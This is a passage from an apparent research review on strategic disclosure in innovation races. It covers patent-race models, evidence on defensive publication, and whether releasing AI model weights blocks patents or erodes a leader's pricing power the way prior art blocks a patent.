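In Gill's model, the lagging firm can only quit or continue. Most firms can also work harder or slow down, and news of a leader's breakthrough can lead them to do either. Kocourek (2021), in *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, studies a race in which each firm needs two breakthroughs to win. A firm chooses its effort continuously, and doubling its effort quadruples its running cost. After the first breakthrough, it can prove its success without revealing anything useful. For example, a drug company might publish audited trial results without describing the drug, and Samsung showed its folding phone on video.

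When a firm reveals its first breakthrough, a rival without one slows down because it learns that it is behind, but a rival that already has one speeds up because it learns that the firms are level and the next breakthrough decides the race. Solving the model with all progress public, and with a research cost slightly below the level at which firms start to reveal, shows that a firm with no breakthrough cuts its effort by about 29 percent after its rival's first, while a firm that already has one raises its effort by about 48 percent. Announcements by AI laboratories could lead close competitors to speed up for the same reason.

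The firm that reveals a breakthrough first also ends up knowing less than its rival, because the rival will never reveal one in return. Kocourek finds that if both firms have succeeded but only one has said so, the firm that kept its breakthrough secret is better off.

Revealing a breakthrough therefore pays only if the rival is likely to stay behind for a long time, which in this model means that research must be slow and expensive. Kocourek finds the cut-offs numerically, using a single ratio that combines the cost of effort, the discount rate and the prize:

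difficulty = cost coefficient × discount rate ÷ prize

Below about 0.11, firms never reveal. Above about 0.17, the first firm to succeed reveals at once. Between these values, a successful firm would like its rival to know but would prefer the rival to reveal first, so it reveals only with some probability or after a delay.

At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a firm whose research costs are at the upper cut-off would have to spend about 1.7 times the whole prize every year to make one breakthrough a year. At the lower cut-off, it would have to spend about 1.1 times the prize. Firms facing such costs would work much more slowly, and a laggard would need a long time to catch up.

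Kocourek also finds that, however difficult the research, the firms get higher payoffs when they can choose whether to reveal than when they must always reveal or never can. The comparison doesn't include customers, who may prefer whichever rule brings the product sooner.

### The case for secrecy

A rival that learns of a breakthrough may change what it works on as well as how hard it works. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model firms that can develop a product with an old technology or first search for a faster one. In their example of Covid-19 vaccines, Oxford–AstraZeneca used the established viral-vector method, while Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used mRNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use.

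Suppose developing a product with the old technology takes ten months on average. Finding the new technology takes five, and developing a product with it takes two more. Discoveries and finished products arrive at random, so a firm may succeed early. While neither firm has the new technology, both should look for it. Once one firm finds it, the other has a one in seven chance of winning if it keeps searching and a one in six chance if it switches to developing with the old technology. A rival that knows about the discovery will therefore switch, which makes it slightly more likely to win.

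The firm with the discovery could patent it and license it to the rival. If both firms used the new technology, the product would arrive in one month on average, compared with about 1.7 months if the discovery stayed secret and the rival kept searching. But the rival would now accept a licence only if it left the rival at least as well off as switching to the old technology would.

Suppose each firm spends c a month and the winner earns V. Licensing is then worth 5V/6 − c/3 to the firm with the discovery, and secrecy is worth 6V/7 − 12c/7, so secrecy is better when V exceeds 58c. Faster development saves the firms only their running costs, because the winner's reward is the same however quickly the race ends. But the rival's better odds under licensing cost the leader more as the reward grows.

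These figures are based on the assumption that a firm can keep using its secret technology even if the rival later finds and patents it, a legal protection known as a prior-use defence. Without this defence, a firm that conceals a discovery could lose the right to use it.

Kim and Poggi find that when the reward is large and the prior-use defence is strong, firms conceal their discoveries, which slows innovation. If the defence is weak, or if it is strong but the reward is moderate, firms patent and license instead. If the reward is too small, no firm does research. With a strong defence, raising the reward therefore speeds up innovation up to a point, then slows it down.

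In Ponce's model, the effect of a larger reward depends on how much publishing helps the rival's research. If it helps only a little or moderately, a bigger advantage from being the only firm with the best technology leads to more disclosure and more research. If it helps a great deal, the same change can lead to more secrecy and less research. The two models differ in what the rival does with the information, so neither result necessarily applies to an industry where rivals can both copy a discovery and change course because of it.

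Firms can also disclose their failures. Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti (2025), in *Information disclosure in preemption races*, study firms considering the same risky project. Each runs its own tests, which may reveal that the project is bad, and the first to invest takes the whole return. If failures stay private, a firm that is first to invest has reason to worry that its rivals held back because their tests showed the project was bad. Economists call this the winner's curse.

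Publishing failures removes that worry, but Bobtcheff and colleagues find that the amount of disclosure makes no difference to welfare when firms are alike and the winner takes everything. Suppose a project costs 80, has a 50 percent chance of being good, and pays 100 if it is good. A firm breaks even once it is 80 percent sure. If a bad project takes two years on average to fail a test, a single firm that has seen no failure becomes that confident after about 2.8 years. Two firms that share their failures get there after about 1.4 years. But each then invests as soon as it expects to break even, because waiting longer would let the other go first, so neither expects to make a profit.

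A firm that discloses more than its rival puts itself at a disadvantage in the race. If A publishes its failures and B doesn't, B learns from both sets of tests, while A learns only from its own and has to worry about what B is hiding. Both firms therefore have a reason not to disclose even their failures.

Policies that push every firm to disclose more can lower welfare in this model, because welfare is highest when the firms' disclosure rates differ most. Closely matched firms compete away the value of the project by investing too early. Bobtcheff and colleagues recommend making the race less winner-take-all before promoting transparency. If a government pays firms to disclose, a moderate subsidy works best because it is the most likely to lead only one of the two firms to disclose. But their measure of welfare counts only the firms' payoffs, so it leaves out the benefit to patients or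 outside researchers, which is a large part of the argument for publishing failed drug trials.

### Conditions for disclosure

| What disclosure would do | The leader discloses if | The leader stays silent if |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the value of the patent | The laggard is close to quitting and most of the value survives | It is already very likely to win |
| Lengthen the race | Its research is cheaper than the laggard's | The extra rounds cost more than the laggard's exit is worth |
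| Block a rival's patent on a finished invention | A rival's patent would hurt more than better-informed competition | The publication would greatly help the rival's research |
| Correct the laggard's view of its chances | The laggard is overconfident and far from catching up | The rival is level or soon will be, or a private demonstration is possible |
| Show that the leader will finish | Development is costly and spillovers are weak | The laggard already expects it to finish, or its result would teach too much |
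| Allow it to license a new technology | The reward is moderate, or secrecy could cost it the right to use the technology | The reward is large and it can safely keep using the technology in secret |

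## What has early disclosure done in industries other than AI?

The models assume that firms know roughly where they stand in a race and can work out how a rival will respond to a publication. This is hard to test, because firms rarely admit to publishing to hurt a competitor and nobody can see what the competitor would have done otherwise. Researchers have mostly relied on interviews with patent managers and on changes in the law that made disclosure compulsory or more useful, though one team ran its own research contest.

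### How companies use defensive publication

Henkel and Pangerl (2008), in *Defensive Publishing*, report on 56 interviews from 2005 and 2006. Of the interviewees, 44 were patent professionals at 37 companies, most of them large and German. Twenty-six of the companies (70 percent) published defensively at least occasionally. Among the 22 that gave figures, the share of inventions published this way ranged from under 1 percent to 35 percent, with a median between 6 and 10 percent.

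The companies published in different ways. Twelve used commercial services that put descriptions online and keep a dated print copy. Eleven sometimes filed national patent applications they didn't intend to pursue, because the patent office would publish them anyway (in Germany this cost €50). Two pinned notices to a board at the factory gate and had a notary confirm them. One interviewee suggested publishing in a small Danish magazine for farmers. A company that publishes where nobody will look is creating evidence to use later if another firm gets a patent, not trying to deter anyone.

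Interviewees most often gave two reasons for publishing. They doubted that the invention was patentable, or they wanted to stop others from patenting something that the company needed to use but didn't need to own. Henkel and Pangerl compare the expected value of applying for a patent, publishing and keeping quiet, and an example shows how the first reason works. Suppose that freedom to use an invention is worth 100 to a firm, and exclusive rights would add 20. An application costs 10 and a publication costs 1. If the firm keeps quiet, there is a 50 percent chance that someone else reinvents the idea and applies for a patent. Let g be the chance that the patent office grants a patent on it, and assume that any patent is enforceable. Then

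value of applying = 100 − 10 + 20g

value of publishing = 100 − 1

value of secrecy = 0.5 × 20 + 100 × (1 − 0.5g)

Secrecy is best if g is below 22 percent, because neither the firm nor a rival is likely to get a patent. Publishing is best if g is between 22 and 45 percent, because the firm can't count on getting a patent and a rival might get one. Applying for a patent is best if g is above 45 percent. This holds even if the firm isn't in a race.

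Henkel and Pangerl also asked 36 of the company interviewees about the idea that a laggard might publish to catch up in a patent race. None of them knew of a case. Twenty-six dismissed the idea as "very theoretical", and eight of the nine who thought it possible immediately raised objections. The most common objection, from 19 people, was that companies don't know how far along their competitors are. Thirteen said a laggard would instead try to patent its partial result.

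These are opinions from an unrepresentative sample, and a patent manager may not know why a research director wanted something published. Still, most of these companies worked under European rules, which already gave priority to the first applicant, and that should have made it easier to block a leader than it was in the United States at the time. But European law generally offers no grace period, so a laggard that published would also have lost its own chance at a patent.

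IBM's disclosures had little to do with races either. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings matched the company's patents to its *Technical Disclosure Bulletin* and interviewed former research directors. IBM published 24 percent of its reported inventions defensively in 1958 and 72 percent in 1967. Disclosures by its semiconductor inventors rose from 54 in 1969 to 201 in 1970, the year after the US government opened a new antitrust case against the company. After allowing for IBM's size and research spending, Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings estimate that the share of inventions it disclosed was about 19 percentage points higher during the case than before it.

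They conclude that IBM published because it couldn't safely enforce its patents, not to slow a leader or scare off a follower. IBM's researchers also had their own reasons to publish disclosures. The company's reward scheme gave three points for a patent, one for a defensive disclosure and none for a scientific article, and a disclosure took much less time than a patent.

The disclosures included valuable work. Inventors with at least one very highly cited patent made up 9.5 percent of all inventors but contributed 21.5 percent of the disclosures. In one of IBM's markets, disk drives, most of the firms that entered between 1977 and 1989 had arrived by 1984, while IBM was publishing heavily. This is weak evidence that publishing valuable work didn't deter rivals, since a growing market attracts entrants anyway and even more might have come if IBM had published less.

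In 1976, the year after it settled an antitrust case, Xerox published 456 inventions defensively and filed 460 patents. Rivals entered the copier market and Xerox lost its dominance. But the settlement had also required Xerox to license its patents at little or no charge, so nobody can say how much the disclosures contributed to that loss.

### Do laggards publish more when blocking gets easier?

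The America Invents Act of 2011 switched the United States to a filing-date rule, which allowed a much larger test of whether laggards publish to block patents. If they do, they should have published more once the switch made blocking easier.

*Strategic Scientific Disclosure* compares the scientific papers that 821 American companies published in 2008–2010 with those they published in 2013–2015, across 462 patent classes. It counts a company as a laggard in a class if the share of its patents that fall in that class is in the bottom quarter among companies active there. IBM, for example, is a laggard in aircraft, which account for 0.004 percent of its patents, compared with 9.4 percent of Boeing's.

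Companies increased their publications in laggard classes by about 2.5 percent relative to other classes. That would be one more paper a year for a company that published 40 a year in the fields related to such a class. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly assigned the laggard label to each company's classes 1,000 times.

The increase was also larger where the blocking theory predicts. Companies that sought few patents abroad, for which the American change mattered most, published 9 percent more in their laggard classes, while companies that sought many published 2.2 percent more. The increase was 2.8 percent in classes where inventors often changed employers, which let companies learn more about each other's progress, and there was no clear effect where inventors moved less. This difference fits the complaint of Henkel and Pangerl's interviewees that firms usually don't know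 their competitors' position.

The study also found that, among rejected patent applications from the laggards' competitors in these classes, the share rejected for lack of novelty rose by 1.2 percentage points and the share rejected for obviousness rose by 5 points. One would expect the larger rise in obviousness rejections if partial results were blocking the applications. But the study doesn't trace the rejections to particular papers, so something else that changed in the same classes could have caused the increases.

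The extra papers may also have appeared because some companies gave up on patenting in an area. A company that does this no longer needs to keep its scientists quiet until it has filed, so it may let them publish. The increase was clearest among companies with more debt and in classes with fewer experienced patent lawyers. A laggard in either situation might want to block a rival cheaply, but it might also just stop patenting.

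Companies filed fewer patents in their laggard classes after the change and were more likely to stop filing there altogether. Some of that decline probably comes from the method. A class counted as a laggard class only if the company had filed a patent there between 2008 and 2010, so filings could fall further there than in classes where the company had never filed.

A small share of a company's patents is also a rough measure of whether it is trailing in a race, since IBM may never have been racing Boeing. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* therefore gives reasonable evidence that a change in patent law led some firms to publish more where they were weak, and weaker evidence that they did so to stop a particular rival. The patent managers Henkel and Pangerl interviewed might not have noticed an average increase this small, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

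### Do rivals retreat?

Researchers can study deterrence more closely in clinical trials, because drug companies disclose them project by project. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) examines how a company responds when a competitor discloses that it is starting an early-phase trial, a sign that the project has cleared the earlier stages of research.

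Companies invest less in a therapeutic area after such a disclosure by a strong rival, and more after one by a weak rival. Their response also depends on their own strength and on how relevant the disclosure is to their work.

A rival's trial can make a company more confident that a type of drug will work but less likely to be first, which may explain the difference. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the drug type will work. If it does, the first company to finish earns 100, and the company has an even chance of being first. Its expected winnings are 15, and it must spend 10 to continue. A rival's trial then raises the chance that the drug type will work to 45 percent. If the rival is strong, so that the company's chance of being first falls to 20 percent, its expected winnings drop to 9 and it should quit. If the rival is weak and the chance of being first falls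 only to 40 percent, its expected winnings rise to 18.

Zhang's finding is the most direct support for the idea that a strong firm can discourage others by revealing interim success. It also shows why a laggard should be careful, since its disclosure may attract competition. But companies decide for themselves when to start trials, so other causes are possible. A scientific advance could bring several companies into an area at about the same time, which might look as if a weak rival's disclosure had encouraged them. Such an advance less easily explains why companies invest less after a strong rival's disclosure. They might, however, be responding to the strong rival's project itself, which they could have heard about in some other way.

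News that a trial has started also reveals little about how to make the drug. If it had given competitors more technical help, it might not have deterred any of them.

Companies can reveal even less by announcing that they have applied for a patent. The application normally stays secret for 18 months, so competitors learn that an invention exists and may soon be protected, but not how it works. ProPhotonix, which makes LED and laser products, issued a press release like this about a heat sink in 2015.

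Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model how a follower might react when the leader announces a research success. If the two firms' chances of success aren't closely linked, the follower mainly learns that it may end up infringing a patent, so it may drop its own project. If their chances are closely linked, the leader's success suggests that the follower would succeed too, so it may start a project. The leader also has to consider how the news will affect competition between their current products.

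They then collected 1,797 press releases that American companies issued about pending patents between 2015 and 2021. At least one company made an announcement in 35.2 percent of the 159 industries where firms tended to pull back when a competitor became more aggressive, compared with 29.8 percent of the 151 industries where firms tended to respond in kind. Announcements were also less common in industries where companies described their products in similar terms, which Angenendt and Ganglmair use as a stand-in for closely linked research.

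Both patterns fit the model, although the gap between the two groups of industries is modest. Neither shows that a rival gave anything up, because the data cover only where companies made announcements. Many announcements probably weren't aimed at rivals. Announcements were more common in industries with a large share of very small firms, which may have wanted to attract investors.

### When the law makes everyone disclose earlier

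The effects of a disclosure are hard to separate from a firm's reasons for making it. One American law helps because it changed the timing of disclosure for almost everyone at once. Before the law took effect, the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent. The office then began publishing applications 18 months after filing by default, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000, though inventors who didn't seek foreign patents could opt out.

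Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, study whether early disclosure stopped inventors from repeating each other's work. For each patent, they count how often examiners cited it when rejecting part of a later application as not new or obvious. Each of these rejections suggests that a second inventor had repeated earlier work.

The main test compares patents filed in the month before the law took effect with patents filed in the month after. The later patents blocked about 10 to 13 percent fewer claims in the United States and 5 to 10 percent fewer in Europe. Across this test and two other methods, one of which compares the American and European versions of the same invention, the reduction ranged from 2.9 to 14.3 percent.

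Rejected claims are only a proxy for wasted research, because a lawyer who reads a published application can word a new one to avoid overlapping with it, even if the research behind the new one is just as repetitive. Lück and colleagues also found a fall in applications that inventors eventually abandoned, which suggests that the law changed more than the wording of applications. The American data are also limited to rejections from March 2008 onwards, but the European data go back to 1977 and show a smaller effect in the same direction.

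Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, study the same law, which they say brought forward disclosure of most American patents by two years. They compare these patents with European "twins" that the law didn't affect. Later inventors cited the American patents more often and sooner. They also report that very similar patents came to overlap less, while distant but related ones came to overlap more. Inventors seem to have moved away from what others had already claimed and made more use of those ideas in other areas.

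Earlier disclosure doesn't seem to have discouraged research overall. Hegde and colleagues found that companies more exposed to long delays in granting patents, where the law made more difference, increased their research spending by 4 percent for each standard deviation of extra delay. The study compares companies with one another, so it can't show what happened to total spending, but its result is hard to reconcile with a general decline.

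The law differs from defensive publication because the inventors had already filed, so early disclosure didn't stop them from getting their patents. These studies therefore show what happens when rivals learn things sooner, but not what happens when a publication makes the prize smaller.

### An experiment with unfinished work

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a programming contest for *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse* so that they could control who saw what. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a website that hosts such contests, and gave them two weeks to write a program for annotating genetic sequences. An automated test scored each program for speed and accuracy, and participants could submit any number of versions.

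Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided the programmers into three groups of about 244 with a similar mix of skill. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code. In the open group, everyone could read each program as soon as its author submitted it. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second. Each group competed for $2,000. In the closed group, the five best entrants took all the money. In the open group, they took half, and the other half went to people whose code the winners said they had used.

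| | Closed group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 99 |
| Average hours worked, by their own account | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Different technical approaches tried | 27 | 19 |
| Median score, out of 100 | 13 | 11 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort on every measure. Fewer people took part, and each participant submitted about three programs instead of seven. Of the 33 active participants in the open group, 30 read other people's code, looking at about 34 programs each.

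The open group still produced a much better program. Its typical entrant did no better than the closed group's, but its entrants near the top did far better. Boudreau and Lakhani report that scores in the open group rose smoothly over time and eventually clustered near the maximum, while scores in the closed group were more erratic. The open group explored less, partly because it submitted fewer programs and partly because each active participant tried slightly fewer approaches.

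Everyone could see the scores and rankings in both groups, so people in the closed group knew how far behind they were. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from being able to read the code or from the prizes. Boudreau and Lakhani can't fully separate these two causes, because the top prize was half as large in the open group, which could have reduced effort by itself.

The experiment also had only one group under each set of rules, although the third group's results supported the main comparison. Because everyone in the open group had to share, the experiment can't show when a competitor would choose to share. It does show that disclosure can reduce rivals' effort and still speed up progress, because each rival has less to work out alone.

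That result may depend on the kind of problem. This problem rewarded steady improvement, and people could see immediately from an automated test what worked. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest that sharing unfinished work is more useful when an effective solution is already known. When there isn't one, they think it may be better to share only finished solutions, so that people try a wider range of ideas.

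### Which predictions hold up?

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that disclosure helps other people's research. The contest showed this directly, and follow-on work also sped up after the patent office began publishing applications earlier.

Some evidence supports Parchomovsky and Bar's prediction that firms that are behind in a race publish to block patents, but the effect is small and the motive uncertain. Nobody has tested the more specific predictions about timing, such as Bar's that a firm that is behind publishes when its rival is close to winning. A test would need data on both firms' progress through the same race, which firms mostly keep secret.

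Zhang's results support the idea that a leader can make rivals retreat by revealing progress. The strategy in Lichtman and colleagues' model is different: the firm deters rivals by publishing enough to damage the patent. None of these studies shows a leader gaining from that strategy. Predictions about secrecy are even harder to check, because researchers can't count results that stay hidden. Gill predicts that a leader will hide its best results, and Kim and Poggi predict that firms will conceal new technologies when the reward is large.

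No one has measured whether disclosure slows a whole race. That would require comparing how long similar inventions took with and without disclosure. Existing studies instead measure papers, patent rejections, spending or the number of projects, which don't necessarily show whether an invention arrived sooner or later. When a drug company drops a project after a strong rival's disclosure, the drug may arrive later because the leader has less competition, or no later if the company that quit would not have finished first anyway. Drug development is probably the best place to measure the effect, because trial and approval dates are public.

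## Can released weights block exclusive control as a publication blocks a patent?

A publication blocks a patent if it counts as prior art and discloses enough of what a later applicant claims. Weights that anyone can download probably count as prior art, but they mainly disclose how to run a model, while much of what a developer would want to own is the knowledge of how to make one.

### Are weights prior art?

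The U.S. Code's *Conditions for patentability; novelty* (2017), section 102 of the patent statute, bars patents on anything that was already patented, described in a printed publication, in public use, on sale or "otherwise available to the public" before the filing date. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) calls the last category a "catch-all" in *Otherwise Available to the Public*, part of its manual for examiners. Model weights aren't much like a printed publication, but weights that anyone can download should fit the catch-all category.

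A public source defeats novelty only if it enables a skilled person to make the invention. The USPTO's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* illustrates this with two disputes about plants. In the first, catalogues had printed colour pictures of a rose more than a year before the breeder applied for a patent. The pictures didn't block the patent, because breeders couldn't reproduce the rose without grafting information that the catalogues left out. In the second, publications describing a cotton variety did count against the patent, because its seeds had been on sale for more than a year and a grower could plant them.

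Weights are more like the seeds than the pictures, because anyone with the file and the code to run it can use the model and copy it exactly without knowing how the developer trained it. Someone who later tried to patent that network's architecture, or the released way of running it, would probably fail. The release is less likely to block a patent on a new training method, because weights reveal little about the training data or the order of the training steps, just as cotton seeds don't show a grower how the breeder developed the variety. The USPTO's examples are plants, mice and chemical compounds, so applying them to neural networks is an inference.

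A source that discloses too little to defeat a patent for lack of novelty can still help show that an invention was obvious. According to a court decision that the USPTO quotes, even the description of a device that doesn't work is prior art "for all that it teaches". An examiner could combine an unusual arrangement of layers in a released model with a published paper to reject a later application as obvious.

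European law leads to a similar result by a different route. Article 54(2) of the European Patent Convention counts as prior art everything made available to the public by written or oral description, by use or in any other way. A dispute between Mitsui Chemicals and Borealis over a sealing material for solar cells raised the question of whether a polymer already on sale counts if nobody else can reproduce it. *G 0001/23* (2025), a decision of the European Patent Office's highest judicial body, held that a product on the market can't be excluded from the prior art for that reason alone. The office's *Press Communiqué of 2 July 2025 concerning decision G 1/23 (“Solar cell”)* (2025) explains that getting the product from the market is itself a way of reproducing it.

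Downloading another copy of a model is even easier, though the case was about a product for sale, not a free download. A closed model might be treated differently, because a customer who sends questions to a company's server never possesses the model.

The European decision doesn't make a manufacturer's secret process prior art. A training method would be prior art only if people could work it out from the weights or read about it elsewhere.

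### What a technical report adds

Many developers publish a technical report with the weights, and that report is the part of a release most like an ordinary defensive publication. In Europe, published technical information about a marketed product is prior art even if nobody can reproduce the product from it. In the United States, if a source describes every element of the claimed invention, an examiner can presume that what it describes works, and the applicant then has to show that it doesn't work. The source needn't include proof that the method works well.

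A report that sets out every step of a training method could therefore block a later patent on that method, even without benchmark results or the original data, as long as a skilled team could follow the steps with its own data. If the report leaves out a step, it is much weaker against a patent that depends on that step. The open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman checked described the stages of training but left out the code. Reports like these are more likely to block broad patents on a general recipe than narrow ones on, say, how to filter the data. Nobel and colleagues point out that developers also have a legal reason to say little about their data, because documenting it helps copyright owners sue them.

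When a developer publishes a method, a rival can't immediately assume that nobody will own it, because the American grace period gives the developer a year after publishing to apply for a patent. If someone else publishes the same material later in that year, that publication doesn't count against the developer's application either.

The second limit is that prior art blocks only patent applications filed after it. A developer might release a model before it can see that someone else has already applied to patent part of it.

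### How much of a frontier developer's advantage is patented?

Several of the leading AI developers patent very little. In the United States in 2025, Samsung filed 682 AI patent applications, Google 671 and Microsoft 585, while OpenAI filed 27 and Anthropic seven, according to IFI Claims figures in Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026). DeepSeek and xAI filed none, and according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), neither held a patent or application anywhere in the world.

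These developers' few patents mostly cover products. In *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) counts 35 OpenAI filings worldwide by late 2025. They cover features such as image generation and text editing, not model architectures, and WIPO infers that OpenAI relies mainly on trade secrets and speed. PatentVest, a patent analysis firm, reports that Anthropic owns about 17 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) but acquired nearly all of them and originally filed only about one, on an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest also warns that the 18-month publication delay hides recent filings, so these developers may have started to patent more than the counts show.

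Prior art does little to reduce a leader's prize if the leader relies mainly on secrecy. In Lichtman and colleagues' first example, publishing cut the prize from 100 to 70. If only 10 of that 100 depended on patents, the same publication would remove 30 percent of the 10, leaving a prize of 97.

| | Before publication | Prize depends entirely on a patent | A tenth of the prize depends on patents |
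|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize | 100 | 70 | 97 |
| Laggard's expected payoff if it stays | 5 | −3.5 | 8.65 |
| Leader's expected payoff if the laggard stays | 25 | 3.5 | 18.35 |

The leader's publication gives the laggard more reason to stay in the race, because the laggard can use what was disclosed and the prize is almost as large as before.

Publishing can still damage a trade secret directly. Trade secret law doesn't protect against independent discovery, so a laggard that works out the leader's method on its own can publish it. Releasing weights does less damage than publishing a report because weights reveal less of the method. Training data is harder still for an outsider to expose. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says trade secrecy is often the most natural protection for data but is hard to enforce, and recommends combining it with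 contracts and technical access controls.

Disclosure doesn't give anyone more chips, and Nobel and colleagues argue that releasing weights openly does little for competition if a handful of firms still control computing power.

Prior art matters more against companies that patent heavily. WIPO counts 1,083 generative AI patent families at Google's parent Alphabet, 865 at Microsoft and 2,985 at SoftBank. A developer with no patents has nothing to offer in a cross-licensing deal if one of these companies accuses it of infringement, so it benefits from anything that keeps their future patents narrow. IBM used to publish for a similar reason. The patents might not hold up anyway, since IPWatchdog notes that AI inventions still face challenges over patent eligibility in the United States.

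### A bar set by customers

Released weights can also limit exclusive control through the market. A closed developer can charge only for its model's advance over the best free model, much as an inventor can patent only an advance over what is already public. Suppose a closed model is worth $100 a month to a business and the best free model is worth $40. Leaving running costs aside, the business will pay up to $60 a month for the closed model. If a laggard then releases a free model worth $70, the business will pay at most $30 for the closed model, even though it is as good as before.

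The same thing happened to Parchomovsky's chip designer when a rival published a slower design, but the chip designer lost the patent completely because the remaining advance was too small to qualify. Customers don't require a minimum improvement, so a developer whose model is worth 5 more to them than the free one can still charge up to 5.

This makes releasing weights less useful to a laggard than publishing is under patent law, where a partial result can block the leader's whole claim. Releasing a half-trained model has no effect on the leader's prices, and neither does releasing a finished model worth 35 if customers can already get one worth 40 for free. To affect those prices, the laggard has to pay for a full training run and end up with one of the best free models available.

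Released weights limit a leader's advantage only if open developers keep releasing new models. A product remains prior art in Europe even after the manufacturer withdraws it, so it continues to limit what others can patent. Released weights also remain available, but the best closed models keep improving. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites tests of cyber skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which the leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute's previous estimate was six to ten months. Nobel and colleagues cite a broader estimate from October 2025 of about three months. By any of these figures, a leader keeps a new capability to itself for months, whereas a patent typically lasts 20 years. If open releases stopped and the value of the best closed model rose by 5 a month, an advantage of 30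 would double in six months.

A weights release works faster than a publication because it supplies a product. Someone who downloads weights can start using the model or selling access to it as soon as they have the hardware. Commey reports the institute's estimates of what one long cyber test would cost at advertised prices: about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models don't necessarily perform equally well for the money, but gaps that large put pressure on the leader to cut its prices for any task a cheaper model can handle.

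Hardware limits who can take advantage of this. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, leaving no room for the computation itself. By contrast, the larger of the two gpt-oss models that OpenAI released in 2025 runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Most customers would have to rent a model the size of Kimi K3 from a hosting company, so the leader competes against the hosting price rather than a price of zero.

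### What a licence keeps exclusive

A firm that publishes an invention to block patents can't choose who benefits, because the publication itself doesn't restrict anyone from using the idea, including the firm's closest competitor. A developer that releases weights, by contrast, can attach conditions. It can reserve commercial use for itself, or forbid others from selling access to the model or using its outputs to train competing models.

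These conditions can make a release selective, which a defensive publication cannot be. The Llama 3.1 licence requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission, so Meta can refuse the model to a rival of its own size, while thousands of smaller firms can use it to avoid paying a closed developer.

Conditions on how released weights may be used probably don't weaken the release's effect on later patents. A published patent is prior art against every later applicant, even though others need the owner's permission to use the invention. Information counts if the public could get it, even if the public wasn't free to make money from it. A developer that gave weights only to selected researchers under a confidentiality agreement would have a weaker case that they were prior art.

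A licence's effect also depends on enforcement, and the developer may never learn that a small company has broken the terms. Large companies are easier to find and have more to lose in court, so licence terms probably bind them best.

### Five kinds of disclosure

In the table, a laggard makes the first four disclosures, and the leaked model is the leader's. The patent effects apply only to applications filed after the disclosure.

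| Disclosure | What nobody can now own | What the leader still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | A patent on the released architecture, and the sale of anything the free model does equally well | Its methods, data and chips, and whatever its own model does better |
| Weights with a method report | The same, plus a patent on the training method described | Its data, its unpublished methods and its model's remaining advantage |
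| A paper without weights | A patent on the method described | The market for finished models, until someone else trains one |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | A patent on the released architecture | Sales to customers that the licence excludes, plus its model's advantage elsewhere |
| Leaked weights | For anyone but the leader, a patent on the leaked architecture | Sales to customers who won't use a stolen model, and for a year its own right to apply in the United States |

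Mistral's 2023 release of its 7B model was close to a weights-only release, because the company did not disclose the details of its training data. A laggard that releases a model this way gives that model away but keeps some of its know-how secret, so it could still make and sell the next one.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, along with six smaller models. Its report explained how it had taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, by rewarding it for answers that a program could check. Anyone who had developed the same method but not yet filed generally lost the chance to patent it. Any developer that had kept a similar method secret could go on using it but no longer had it to itself. Customers also had a free reasoning model to compare with the ones they were paying for. However, DeepSeek didn't release the training data or the full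 training pipeline, as Nobel and colleagues note. R1 is the best of the five cases for the analogy because its report disclosed the method roughly as IBM's bulletins disclosed inventions, and the release also put a free product on the market.

A paper without weights is a defensive publication. It has the clearest legal effect of the five on a training method, but customers can't use it. The first to benefit are firms that can afford a large training run, which probably include the leader's closest competitors. A laggard that wanted to hurt the leader's sales without helping those competitors' research would do better to release weights and say little about the method.

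A restrictive licence's effect on prices depends on whom it excludes. If it allows only research, businesses can't lawfully replace a closed model with the free one, so the leader has little reason to cut its prices. If it excludes only a few giant companies, almost every customer gains an alternative.

In the United States, if someone who got the material from the inventor leaks it, the inventor still has a year to file a patent application, but the leak immediately counts against anyone else's application. The European Patent Convention has a narrower exception, which gives the applicant six months to file after a disclosure that resulted from an evident abuse. A leader whose work is leaked could therefore still patent it by filing quickly, if the work was patentable.

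The leader may also be able to sue companies that knowingly use the stolen file, so a bank or hospital would probably keep paying the leader. Lawsuits wouldn't deter users beyond the reach of the courts, and Commey lists leaks and theft among the ways well-resourced attackers obtain restricted models. The leak therefore does the leader less commercial harm than a deliberate release of the same weights would, though it may do more harm to others.

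### Is releasing weights just a price cut?

The analogy is strongest if exclusive control means the power to charge for something that nobody else offers. Frontier developers get that power mostly from having better models, not from patents, so a rival has to target the product to take it away. The rival can do this by releasing weights, which requires neither a patent examiner's approval nor the leader's consent. Release may also cost a lagging developer little beyond the training run if it couldn't have sold its weaker model for much. Commey lists turning a competitor's product into a commodity among a developer's possible private reasons for releasing weights, along with attracting complementary products and setting a technical standard.

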